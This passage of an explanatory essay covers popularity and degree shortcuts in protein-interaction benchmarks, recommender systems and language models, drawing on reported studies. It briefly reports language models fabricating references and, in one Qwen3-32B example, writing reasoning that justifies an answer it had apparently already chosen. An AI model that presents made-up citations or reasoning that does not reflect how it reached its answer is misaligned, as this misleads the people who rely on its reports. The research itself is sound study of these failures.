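The sum overestimates the shortcut's accuracy because it assumes that the records are never misleading. But most of the retrained methods scored close to these values. The RICHOUX-STRICT test set was designed to avoid hubs, and both the sum and the published accuracies are much lower there.

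In HUANG and PAN, as in the standard link-prediction test, hubs are far more common in the true pairs than in the false ones. Hubs therefore appear mostly in true pairs, and most other proteins appear mostly in false ones.

Bernett and colleagues next rewired the true pairs in the training data, preserving each protein's expected degree, and left the test data unchanged. The models could no longer learn which proteins really interact, yet their scores fell only slightly, and the best accuracy was still 97%.

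Finally, they divided the proteins into two groups with as little sequence similarity between them as possible. They trained the models on pairs within one group and tested them on pairs within the other. Every method performed at or near chance.

### How much was degree and how much was similarity

The test with two groups removes both shortcuts at once, because a protein in the second group has neither records nor close relatives in the training data. It shows that the models had learned almost nothing beyond these shortcuts, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

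Rewiring comes closer to isolating degree. Scores on HUANG and PAN stayed very high, so degree must have been enough to produce most of the performance on those two datasets. But sequence similarity was sometimes enough too. SPRINT, an older program that looks for similar stretches of sequence and does not use degree directly, did about as well as the deep models on the large datasets, though on a different metric. If either shortcut can produce most of a score by itself, their contributions overlap, and there is no single correct way to divide the score between them.

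Models can also pick up degree through similarity between proteins. A hub appears in many training pairs, so a protein that resembles it will match many of them, whatever the partners are, and will tend to get the hub's predictions even if it has no records of its own. This may be why SPRINT still scored up to 0.84 on large datasets after rewiring, a result that Bernett and colleagues could not fully explain.

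Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning*, give a rough way to separate the two. They scored models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. They also calculated it for each protein separately, using only that protein's pairs, and took a weighted average. A model that gives a protein the same answer whatever its partner gets 0 on this per-protein score. The median results on a yeast dataset were roughly:

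| Test pairs | Ordinary score | Per-protein score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Just above 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New proteins only | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Correcting for each protein's own tendency removed about a third of the score, as did testing on new proteins. Doing both removed about half. Some of the remaining 0.15 may come from similarity between the new proteins and those in the training data. Degree was less useful for prediction here than in HUANG, since only 14% of the yeast proteins had records of only one kind.

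Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues conclude from the positive per-protein scores that the models use more than each protein's tendency to interact. This is probably right for new proteins, but the random test pairs are weaker evidence, because a model could score above 0 by ranking a protein's possible partners by their own degree ratios, without having learned which proteins fit together.

*Pitfalls of machine learning models for protein–protein interaction networks* (2024) disputes the role of similarity, reporting that a sequence model's results were consistent across tests with different levels of similarity between training and test proteins. But the paper's main comparison used known proteins, whose records the model could still use. The result is therefore evidence against similarity as the explanation, but not against degree.

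### Newer models on cleaner data

The older models, which had reached accuracies of 95%, did much worse on a stricter test. Bernett and colleagues released a "gold standard" dataset in which no protein appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Similarity between the sets is low, and each protein has about as many negative records as positive ones. The best of the methods they had audited reached an accuracy of 56% on this dataset, where guessing gives 50%.

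Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues found in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau* (2025) that newer models do better, but none they tested exceeded about 65%. The improvement came from ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Two of the older models rose from near chance to 63% when given ESM-2's representations as input, while more elaborate architectures added little. Another group reached 68% by combining several representations based on proteins and text.

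An accuracy of 65% is better than guessing but of limited use for finding new interactions. The best model in the comparison detected 58% of the interacting pairs and misclassified about 28% of the non-interacting pairs as interacting. If there were ten non-interacting pairs for every interacting one, only about one in six of its positive predictions would be correct.

Some of the 65% may still come from similarity. *Addendum*, a 2026 update on the data-splitting program DataSAIL, reports a leakage score of 0.36 for the gold standard and 0.05 for DataSAIL's own split of the data. Leakage is information that passes from the training set to the test set. Retraining the ESM-2 models on DataSAIL's split would show how much of their advantage depends on leakage.

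Developers do not always use the whole dataset either. Several models that Reim and colleagues tested could not handle long proteins and used only 93,719 of the 163,192 training pairs. *PLM-interact*, a 2025 model, also left out the longest pairs and kept about 80% of the training data. Differences of one or two percentage points between papers therefore mean little.

*Sequence-based protein-protein interaction prediction and its applications in drug discovery* (2025) describes progress as slow and calls for test sets of carefully checked interactions that have never been in a public database. *PRING* (2025) instead tests whether a model's predictions, taken together, reproduce the structure and functions of a real interaction network.

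To make it harder for a drug-protein binding model to memorise proteins, Lin and colleagues randomly deleted 70% of each protein's amino-acid features during training and added a statistical correction for the proteins' tendencies. Their model's AUC was 0.676 on new drugs and proteins from BindingDB. On familiar BindingDB pairs, it was only 0.2% behind the best alternative.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that testing only on new items is too strict. Programs that learn from a network need the items to be in it, and keeping every item out of the other sets wastes much of the data. Their alternative keeps familiar items but balances the test records of each one. Suppose proteins P and Q have each been tested with molecules A and B:

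| Test set | P with A | P with B | Q with A | Q with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced overall | Binds | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind |
| Balanced for each item | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind | Binds |

In both test sets, half of the pairs bind. In the first, knowing the protein is enough to get every answer right. In the second, every protein and molecule has a degree ratio of 0.5, meaning that half of its pairs bind, so a model has to know which molecules bind to which proteins.

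On a drug–protein dataset that was balanced overall but not for each item, degree ratios matched MIDTI, a recent deep model. The proteins' ratios alone, with no information about the drug, did about as well. When Ahmadian and colleagues balanced every item, the degree baselines fell close to chance and MIDTI's performance dropped towards theirs. The baselines did well on five datasets of viruses and bacteria in which experiments had confirmed the negatives, so the problem does not come only from treating untested pairs as negatives.

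The proposed repair, UnbiasNet, trains a model on a different balanced subset of the data in each pass. A single balanced subset was not enough because it left out too many examples. UnbiasNet did well on both kinds of test, but it uses the same balancing procedure for training and testing, so a separate laboratory experiment would be stronger evidence that it has learned how molecules bind.

A high degree ratio can also reflect real binding, since some proteins do bind many different molecules. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a 2026 review, names p53 and AKT as hubs that really are central to cell survival. It describes degree shortcuts as plausible but not universal, and recommends checking for them with degree-only baselines, new items or rewired networks. Ahmadian and colleagues also recommend using their balanced test alongside the ordinary one. For a protein with very few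 known binders, a model that relies on the degree ratio will be right about almost every molecule but miss the few binders a drug developer is looking for.

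## Recommender systems that favour what is already popular

A recommender system chooses what its users see and then learns from what they click, so its own choices become part of its training data. In the binding databases, by contrast, chemists decided which pairs to test, and the models only learned from the results.

The popularity of an item, such as a song or film, is its degree, meaning the number of clicks or ratings it has, or only the positive ratings if the records include negative ones. The target is how well the item suits a particular user.

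### What a click records

People can only click on what they have come across. Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, therefore separate liking an item from discovering it and from deciding to rate it. In their terms, the chance that a random user has given an item a positive rating is

p(liked) × p(seen, if liked) × p(rated, if seen and liked)

Only the first factor is purely about taste. The second depends on advertising, friends, search engines and the recommender system itself.

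Suppose 1,000 people use a music service and rate every song they hear. Of these, 600 would like song A, but only 10% have heard it. Only 300 would like song B, but 40% have heard it. If hearing a song has nothing to do with liking it, A gets 60 positive ratings and B gets 120. B is twice as popular by this measure, although half as many people would like it.

The mistake does not show up in the records, because someone who has not rated A may have no interest in it or may never have heard it.

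### The same list for everyone

Most research tests recommenders offline, on past data. Researchers hide some of the ratings, train the system on the rest, and check whether it ranks each user's hidden favourites near the top. If they hide a random 20% of the ratings, B has about 24 hidden positive ratings and A has about 12. Recommending B to everyone then looks twice as good as recommending A. Hidden ratings favour popular items for the same reason that hidden edges favour well-connected nodes in link prediction.

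A list of the most popular items is therefore a useful baseline, because it uses no information about the user. Cañamares and Castells compared it with trained systems on two public collections of film ratings, MovieLens 1M and Netflix. The trained systems included nearest-neighbour methods, which find users or items with similar ratings, and matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and film and calculates how well they match. On a measure that gives more credit for favourites near the top of a ten-item list, the popular list scored about half as high as the trained systems.

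Trained systems can favour popular items too, so the other half may not be personal taste. Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015) found that some recent techniques with good accuracy recommended mostly top sellers or only a tiny fraction of the catalogue.

The usual popularity baseline may also be too weak. Ji, Sun and Zhang point out that it ignores what was popular at the time and can recommend items released after a user's last visit. When they ranked films by their popularity at the moment of each interaction, the baseline improved by 70% or more on MovieLens. With a 70% improvement, a baseline that scored half as high as a trained system would score 85% as high, although the trained system might also improve if it took time into account.

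A weak baseline makes new methods look better than they are. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, retested recommenders that try to infer what a user wants to do. At least one traditional model consistently beat all of them.

*Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues, 2020) found that metrics that count successful recommendations favour popular items, while metrics that count bad ones penalise them. A widely known item collects more positive and more negative ratings, which would explain both effects.

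### When the crowd is a good guide

Recommending popular items may still be reasonable. If many people have liked a song, that is evidence that the next person will like it too. Popularity is also easy to compute, and it works for new users, about whom the system has no data. The best defence of the proxy comes from Cañamares and Castells, who examined when popularity is good evidence of what people will like.

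Popularity ranks items correctly when the chance that someone rates an item depends only on whether they like it. Suppose search engines and friends' advice bring any song to half of the people who would like it and to a tenth of those who would not. Song A then gets 300 positive ratings and B gets 150, which is the right order. More generally, an item's popularity is proportional to the share of people who like it, so the most-popular list is the best possible non-personalised list. The offline test also ranks the items correctly. These results hold even if people rate the things they like more often than the things they dislike, as long as this tendency is the same for every item.

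Popularity is less reliable when exposure differs between items for reasons unrelated to taste, such as marketing budgets. It is then the product of liking and exposure, and the offline test rewards the same product. How much harm this does depends on which of the two varies more:

- If liking varies far more than exposure, the popular list is still close to the best single list.
- If exposure varies far more, the popular list is little better than a random one.
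- If neither dominates, the popular list is usually better than random but not the best.

The average rating puts the songs in the right order in all three cases. If each rating is counted only as positive or negative, the average is the share of ratings that are positive, which is 60% for song A and 30% for song B, however many people have heard them. This is the same quantity as the degree ratio in the binding data. The degree ratio was a shortcut because it ignored the partner, and the average rating similarly ignores the user.

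In practice, exposure probably depends on both taste and the particular item, in which case any outcome is possible. Cañamares and Castells simulated 10,000 random combinations of these influences for a catalogue of 3,700 items. On average, ranking items by popularity scored best in the offline test, and ranking them by average rating scored barely better than random. In true performance, popularity was only just better than random, and average rating was better than popularity.

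To check this, the researchers had about 1,000 people each listen to roughly 100 randomly chosen tracks and report whether they liked each one and had heard it before. Since nobody chose what to hear or what to rate, the answers give an unbiased estimate of taste. To imitate an ordinary dataset, the researchers trained and tested on only the tracks that people already knew. They then checked the results against the full set of answers.

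| How people came to know the tracks | Popular list in the ordinary test | Popular list against the full answers |
|---|---|---|
| As they really had | Far better than random | Slightly worse than random for the top recommendation |
| Shuffled between tracks, so unrelated to taste | Far better than random | Better than random, but worse than the average rating |
| Dependent only on taste | Close to the best single list | Close to the best single list |

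The result in the first row seems odd, since well-known songs are presumably not worse than average. One possible reason is that a system does not recommend songs a user already knows. Suppose half of all people would like a hit, and 90% of them have heard it, as have 10% of the people who would not like it. Of the people who have not heard it, only 10% would like it. An obscure song that 20% of people would like is then a better recommendation for them, even though more people overall like the hit.

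Cañamares and Castells found the same reversal in a trained system when they tested two versions of a nearest-neighbour method, one that favours popular items and one that favours items with high average ratings. The first did better in the ordinary test, but the second did better against the full answers, so a developer who relied on the ordinary test would have chosen the worse version.

This result came from one small music dataset, and the popular list did only slightly worse than random. Later work is more favourable to popularity. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, cites experiments from 2021 in which evaluations on biased and unbiased data largely agreed. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) modelled a cultural market and found that choosing what is popular can help good items reach the top,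 but only if the effort of exploring alternatives falls within a narrow middle range. Outside that range, popularity is more likely to hold quality back.

The defence of popularity also applies only to lists that are the same for everyone. At best, popularity shows what most people like, so a recommender still needs evidence about the individual preferences of a user with unusual tastes.

### From display to training data

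A recommender that ranks by popularity influences its own next training data. It puts popular items where people will notice and click on them, and those clicks raise the items' popularity before the next ranking.

Suppose two items are equally good but start with 60 and 40 clicks because of early luck. A recommender puts the item with more clicks at the top of a long list and the other in the middle. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) studied an online music market that sorted songs by popularity. They found that almost 50% of participants tried the top song and about 5% tried a song in the middle. About 40% of listens led to a download.

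With 100 visitors per round and the same rates, 50 people try the leading item and 20 of them click, while 5 try the other item and 2 of them click.

| | Leading item | Other item | Leader's share of all clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After round 1 | 80 | 42 | 66% |
| After round 2 | 100 | 44 | 69% |
| After round 3 | 120 | 46 | 72% |

If the rule stays the same, the leader's share will approach 91%, because it gets 20 of every 22 new clicks. The result depends heavily on the rule. Dividing the same attention equally would have reduced the leader's share to 56% after three rounds, while dividing it in proportion to past clicks would have kept the share at 60% on average. The lead would never have disappeared, even though nothing about the items justified it.

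This is a causal Goodhart failure, because the system raises the proxy by acting on it, without making either item better. An offline test would not expose the failure, because the ranking helped produce the test data. If a developer tests the ranking on the clicks from round 3, it seems very accurate, since the leader counts as the right answer for 20 of the 22 clicks.

The loop is easier to detect if the system also records what people tried. In every round, 40% of those who tried each item clicked on it, so the click rate shows that the two items are equally good.

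### The Music Lab experiment

Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether an item succeeded because of its early popularity or because it was good. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created a website, the Music Lab, where they could run the same market several times. In two successive experiments, 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

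The researchers randomly assigned about a fifth of participants to an independent group, which saw no information about other people's choices. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Each experiment had about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. If a song's success depended only on its quality, it should have done about equally well in all eight worlds.

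In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. Salganik and Watts later reported how unequally downloads were spread across songs, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. In the second experiment's independent group, it was 0.19.

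The hits also differed between worlds. In both experiments, a song's market share varied more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The first experiment gives the clearest evidence that popularity itself affects success, because the groups differed only in whether they saw download counts. The second is closer to a real recommender, but its results combine the effects of the counts and of position. Comparing the two experiments is less reliable because their participants differed. For example, 36% were female in the first and 74% in the second.

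Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants. Visible popularity again made success more unequal and less predictable. However, outcomes seemed more predictable than in the earlier experiment, possibly because each participant tried twice as many songs, which made good songs less likely to go unnoticed.

The effect seems to come from which songs people discover rather than from a change in their taste. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and concluded that social influence affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded them after listening. In the second experiment, 40% of listens led to a download when people could see the counts, and 38% when they could not. This fits the two-item example, where the click rate stayed the same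 and only exposure changed.

An early lead in popularity does not always last. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not happen for the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover if enough people choose it even when it is less popular. Their choices make it more popular, which encourages others to choose it too.

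Popularity can also change what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,008 participants to choose a small black-and-white image from the 12 latest in a collection, alter it, and add the result. Participants were asked to aim for images that later participants would choose, so popularity was an explicit goal. In half of the 128 collections, people could see how often others had chosen each image.

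Seeing popularity raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69 and made the collections less diverse. Participants were also less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different. For the first 48 of the 60 rounds, other people judged the images in these collections less attractive and less creative. The difference then shrank and may have reversed, though the evidence for that is weak. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that smaller changes slow early improvement but later protect good images from damage.

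### Networks that recommend well-connected people

In recommenders that suggest friends or collaborators, a person's degree has the same role as a song's download count. Subramonian and colleagues worked out why graph convolutional networks favour high-degree people. The common version of these networks combines the features of a node's neighbours, dividing each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees.

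After several rounds, the lists of numbers representing people in the same close-knit group become nearly proportional to one another, and people with more connections within the group have larger numbers. The model scores a pair by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For two people in the same group, the score is therefore roughly proportional to √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are their numbers of connections within the group. This is the square root of the preferential attachment score, so both scores rank pairs within the group in the same order.

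In an invented example from the paper, men in a computer science network average 3 connections within the field and women average 1.25. For the same user, the formula would give a typical man a score about 1.5 times a typical woman's. On ten real networks, the formula generally predicted the model's scores well, though less well for pairs with few connections or dissimilar features.

Subramonian and colleagues added a penalty during training for any difference between two subgroups' average scores. On a citation network, the strongest penalty halved the difference, from 0.145 to 0.072, and lowered the AUC from 0.778 to 0.741. On a social network of basketball players, it removed a much smaller difference without lowering the AUC. The drop in AUC on the citation network may overstate how much the predictions worsened, because a model can raise its score on an ordinary link-prediction test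 by using degree.

### Recommenders built on language models

*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) explains that conventional recommenders give popular items disproportionate weight because those items appear more often in training and so receive more updates. A language model can instead use a description of what someone has enjoyed to look for items with similar themes or styles. The paper cites evidence that recommenders built this way are less biased towards popular items and that careful prompting can reduce the bias further.

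*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that off-the-shelf language models often favour popular items less than traditional systems do, but that they can amplify popularity bias. Off-the-shelf models may favour popular items less because they have not been trained on the platform's clicks. Once developers train them on those clicks, they can learn the same exposure patterns as any other recommender.

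*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found popularity bias in language models. It divided items into those above and below average frequency, then compared how often the less popular items appeared among the models' correct and incorrect predictions. This comparison shows whether a model is less accurate on obscure items, but not whether it recommends popular ones too often. A model could do badly on obscure items simply because it has little information about them.

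### Correcting for what people saw

If a system knows how likely each person was to see each item, it can correct for differences in exposure. Inverse propensity weighting gives each observation a weight of one divided by its propensity, the probability of making that observation. Survey researchers use the same idea when some groups are less likely to answer a questionnaire. To estimate the average of a quantity y over N user–item pairs, the formula is

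estimate = (1/N) × Σ (o · y / p)

where o is 1 if the system observed the pair and 0 if it did not, and p is the propensity. Since o equals 1 with probability p, the average value of o/p is 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average, even though most pairs are missing.

In the two-item example, y is 1 if a visitor would click after trying an item. The chance of trying the leading item was 0.5, so its 20 clicks per round become 20/0.5 = 40. The chance of trying the other item was 0.05, so its 2 clicks become 2/0.05 = 40. Both results are correct, because 40 of the 100 visitors would have clicked on each item if they had tried it.

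Weighting each click by 1/p increases the variance. A visitor who would click on an item contributes 1/p to the total with probability p, and otherwise nothing, which has a variance of (1 − p)/p. This is 1 for the leading item and 19 for the other item. With 40 such visitors for each item, the standard deviation of the estimated total is about 6 for the leader and 28 for the other item. The other item also has a 13% chance of getting no clicks in a round, which would make its estimate zero. The system would need 19 times as many visitors to estimate the other item's click rate as precisely as the leader's.

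Developers can limit the variance by capping the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. With a maximum weight of 10, the other item's estimate has a standard deviation of about 14 instead of 28, but its average falls from 40 to 20. The leader's estimate stays at 40, so the system again favours the item that more people saw. If an item has no chance of being seen, it gets no clicks to weight, and the formula cannot correct for that.

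A platform can learn the propensities, meaning each item's probability of being shown, by recording what it displays and filling some recommendation slots with randomly chosen items. This also gives neglected items a chance to be seen, though users will get some poor recommendations. Cañamares and Castells consider such unbiased data expensive but very informative.

Without such records, a developer has to estimate the propensities and may be tempted to use popularity in their place. Moon and Ko's weight for rare facts similarly divides by a power of an item's popularity. But popularity also reflects what people like. When exposure depended only on taste, song A had 300 positive ratings and song B had 150. Dividing each total by the song's popularity would make the two look equally good, although twice as many people like A.

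## Language models that lean on how often something is mentioned

Language models learn from text in which some people, places and papers appear far more often than others. Frequency became an unintended proxy for truth because training makes a model reproduce what text usually contains, and the usual answer to a question is often right.

### Why next-word training rewards frequency

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Suppose that, of all the places where a phrase occurs, the word w comes next in a share p(w), and the model gives it a probability of q(w). Training reduces the average loss,

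loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

which is lowest when q(w) = p(w) for every word. The ideal model therefore gives each continuation the probability it has in the text, whether or not it is true. If 70% of pages completed "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the ideal prediction would be 70% Sydney, although the capital is Canberra.

A true fact can also be too rare to learn. Each occurrence counts once towards the loss, so a fact that appears 1,000 times has 500 times as much influence as one that appears twice. A model that cannot store everything will usually reduce its loss more by storing the common fact. Drawing edges at random from a network similarly favours hubs, because they have more edges.

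Frequency also affects what a model guesses when it is unsure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the clues in a question is proportional to

P(answer) × P(clues | answer)

If one answer is 50 times as common as another, the clues have to favour the rarer answer by more than 50 to 1 before it becomes the better guess. Weighting answers by how common they are is a good way to predict text, but it is a mistake when the question completely determines the answer. For example, a message whose letters have all moved 13 places along the alphabet has only one correct decoding, however unlikely its wording.

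Earlier models showed such effects. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) linked performance on numerical problems to how often the individual terms occurred in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that accuracy depended on how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about rare facts well. Letting models look up documents reduced the dependence. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from the training objective that models would do better when the correct output was a likely piece of text, and confirmed it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, then tested o1, an early reasoning model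 from OpenAI that works through intermediate steps before answering. Its accuracy at decoding letter-shift messages fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. It did much better than older models on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word.

### How far reasoning helps with rare facts

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may be unable to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after seeing the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted a stored fact as recalled only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it without the passage, including two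 that asked for the fact in reverse.

The results for Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest models tested, were:

| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The model had stored nearly all the facts but recalled the rare ones much less reliably than the common ones. Reasoning narrowed this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

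Reasoning eliminated about 73% of the model's failures to recall popular facts, but only 55% of its failures to recall rare ones. The model failed to recall rare facts 2.4 times as often as popular ones without reasoning, and about 4 times as often with it.

Reasoning mostly helps with facts that a model has stored. Across the models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts the models could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning improves recall, and that weaker models benefit more. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, reasoning nearly doubled the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct.

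The improvement is much smaller for more obscure facts. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of a model's answers were correct. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth of facts, every model failed on more than half.

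When Gemma-4-12B reasoned, the share of facts it reliably knew rose only from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. It also wrote about twice as much reasoning for facts it did not know as for facts it did, and it still almost always got the unknown facts wrong.

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the models lack this knowledge, because for most unknown facts the correct answer never appeared in eight attempts. But they did not show the models the original passages, so the models may have stored some of these facts. Both the facts and the models probably contribute to the difference from the Gemini results. Calderon and colleagues also found many missing facts in small models. The share of missing facts fell from 85% in the Gemma3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion.

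Looking up information can help when a model has nothing to recall. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested entity linking, the task of deciding which database entry a name in a text refers to. Reasoning alone did not significantly improve results on rare entities, but reasoning combined with search did. On these entities, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned and searched scored 5% to 7% higher than an 8-billion-parameter model that did not reason.

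### Which of two rivers is longer

A model can rely on fame even when it can state the relevant facts. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They separately asked each model for the length of each river, so they could compare its choice with both the true lengths and the lengths it had given.

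They did this for ten kinds of item, including cities by population, buildings by height and chemical elements by atomic number. They asked about each pair in twelve ways, using six wordings with the two items in both orders. In half of the wordings they asked for the larger item, and in the other half for the smaller.

Every model would have done better by comparing the numbers it gave than by answering directly. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at the comparisons, so their poor choices did not come from a lack of knowledge.

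Lehmann and colleagues measured an item's fame by page views. For most kinds of item, fame was a weak but useful guide to size. The more famous of two rivers was longer 61% of the time, and the more famous of two countries had the larger population 68% of the time. For buildings, fame was no better than chance. For chemical elements, the more famous one was heavier only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are better known.

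Using fame is therefore reasonable when a model has little information about two rivers. If its own estimates put rivers in the right order only 55% of the time, choosing the more famous river would be more accurate. If the estimates are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to fame, the model should always follow them, even when they favor the less famous river.

Because fame and length go together, a model that chooses famous rivers can seem to know their lengths. To separate the two, the researchers recorded four yes-or-no properties of each question:

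- whether the larger item was also the more famous one
- whether it came first in the question
- whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest"
- whether the model's own numbers put the two items in the right order

These properties can combine in sixteen ways, and the researchers kept the same number of questions for each combination. Choosing by fame therefore gave the right answer exactly half the time, whether or not the model's numbers were right. Like degree-matched false pairs in link prediction, this balance stops the shortcut from raising the overall score.

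They then divided a model's accuracy when a property was present by its accuracy when it was absent. For example, if a model is right 66% of the time when the longer river is the more famous one and 55% of the time when it is not, the ratio is 1.2. The results were:

| Property | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|
| The larger item is more famous | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| The larger item is in the position the model favours | The strongest shortcut in every model, almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
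| The larger item's name is more associated with size | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers give the right order | Up to about 1.5 in the largest models |

Fame had a smaller effect than the order of the two names, which should not have mattered. The effect of fame appeared in models of all sizes, but it is small enough that some unmeasured property of famous items could explain it.

As another check, the researchers predicted each language model's choices with a simple statistical model, using only the order of the items, which item was more famous, and which was more associated with size. This predicted the smallest language models' choices better than their own numbers did, but for the larger ones, the numbers were usually the better predictor.

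Larger models also tended to rely on their own numbers when those numbers were accurate or far apart, and on other cues when the numbers were doubtful. The smallest models made little or no such distinction. This explains how a larger model could do better at comparisons than a smaller one despite having less accurate numbers.

Writing out their reasoning raised the accuracy of the three Qwen3 models tested by 5 to 9 percentage points. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, the effects of fame, order and word association became negligible. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, fame mattered about as much as before, and order still had a strong effect.

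The written reasoning did not always show how a model reached its answer. Sometimes the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to justify the choice. For example, when Qwen3-32B had to name the lower of two mountains, it wrote that Mount Davis was about 1,482 metres high and Grand Colombier about 1,547, and correctly chose Mount Davis. When asked for the heights directly, it gave 2,160 and 1,686 metres, which would have led to the wrong choice. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres.

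Lehmann and colleagues tested only fairly small open models. The leading commercial models are larger and usually reason before answering, so fame probably affects them less in such comparisons, but this experiment did not measure that.

### Citing papers from memory

Unlike a question about two rivers, the choice of which paper to cite has no single correct answer, so it is harder to tell when a model relies too much on popularity. A paper's citation count roughly indicates how often its title and authors appear in a model's training text.

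*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) used citation counts in this way. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no known paper. Among references to real papers, accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word. This was a small sample from one model, but it suggests that models memorize references to highly cited papers much more accurately.

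*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) reports a much larger audit. Ten models produced 69,557 references in four fields, and Naser checked them against three databases. The median citation count of the verified references ranged from 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields themselves.

Part of this difference comes from the study design. The prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so a knowledgeable human would also have chosen papers with more citations than usual. The medians also exclude references that the models got badly wrong. If models reproduce famous papers more accurately, as Niimi found, those papers are more likely to be counted.

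Making references more accurate may also increase the bias towards famous papers, because a model can avoid some errors by citing only papers it has memorized well. GPT-5-mini had the lowest fabrication rate, 11.4%, and its verified references had a median of 1,036 citations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, 56.8%, and a median of 362. The pattern did not hold perfectly across all ten models.

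Naser recommends keeping only references that several models produce, which could have a similar effect. Among titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models produced. The filter would therefore remove many fabrications, but probably also many real papers that are less well known.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with human authors more fairly by keeping the surrounding text the same for both. They hid one citation sentence at a time in 1,746 papers from conferences on language processing and asked six models to fill the gap with the same number of real papers. For the same type of citation, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose.

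The difference was larger when the authors cited a paper to disagree with it or contrast it with their own work. Papers cited for these reasons tended to be recent and less prominent, averaging 322 citations compared with 670 for background references. Models that favour famous papers may therefore be especially likely to miss a new or little-known competitor.

The researchers found 87% of the human authors' references in their database, but only 40% to 82% of the models'. If the missing references were mostly to obscure papers, leaving them out would exaggerate the models' preference for famous ones. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest proportion of references in the database and also differed most from the human authors, so missing references are unlikely to be the main explanation.

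### Choosing papers when citation counts are hidden

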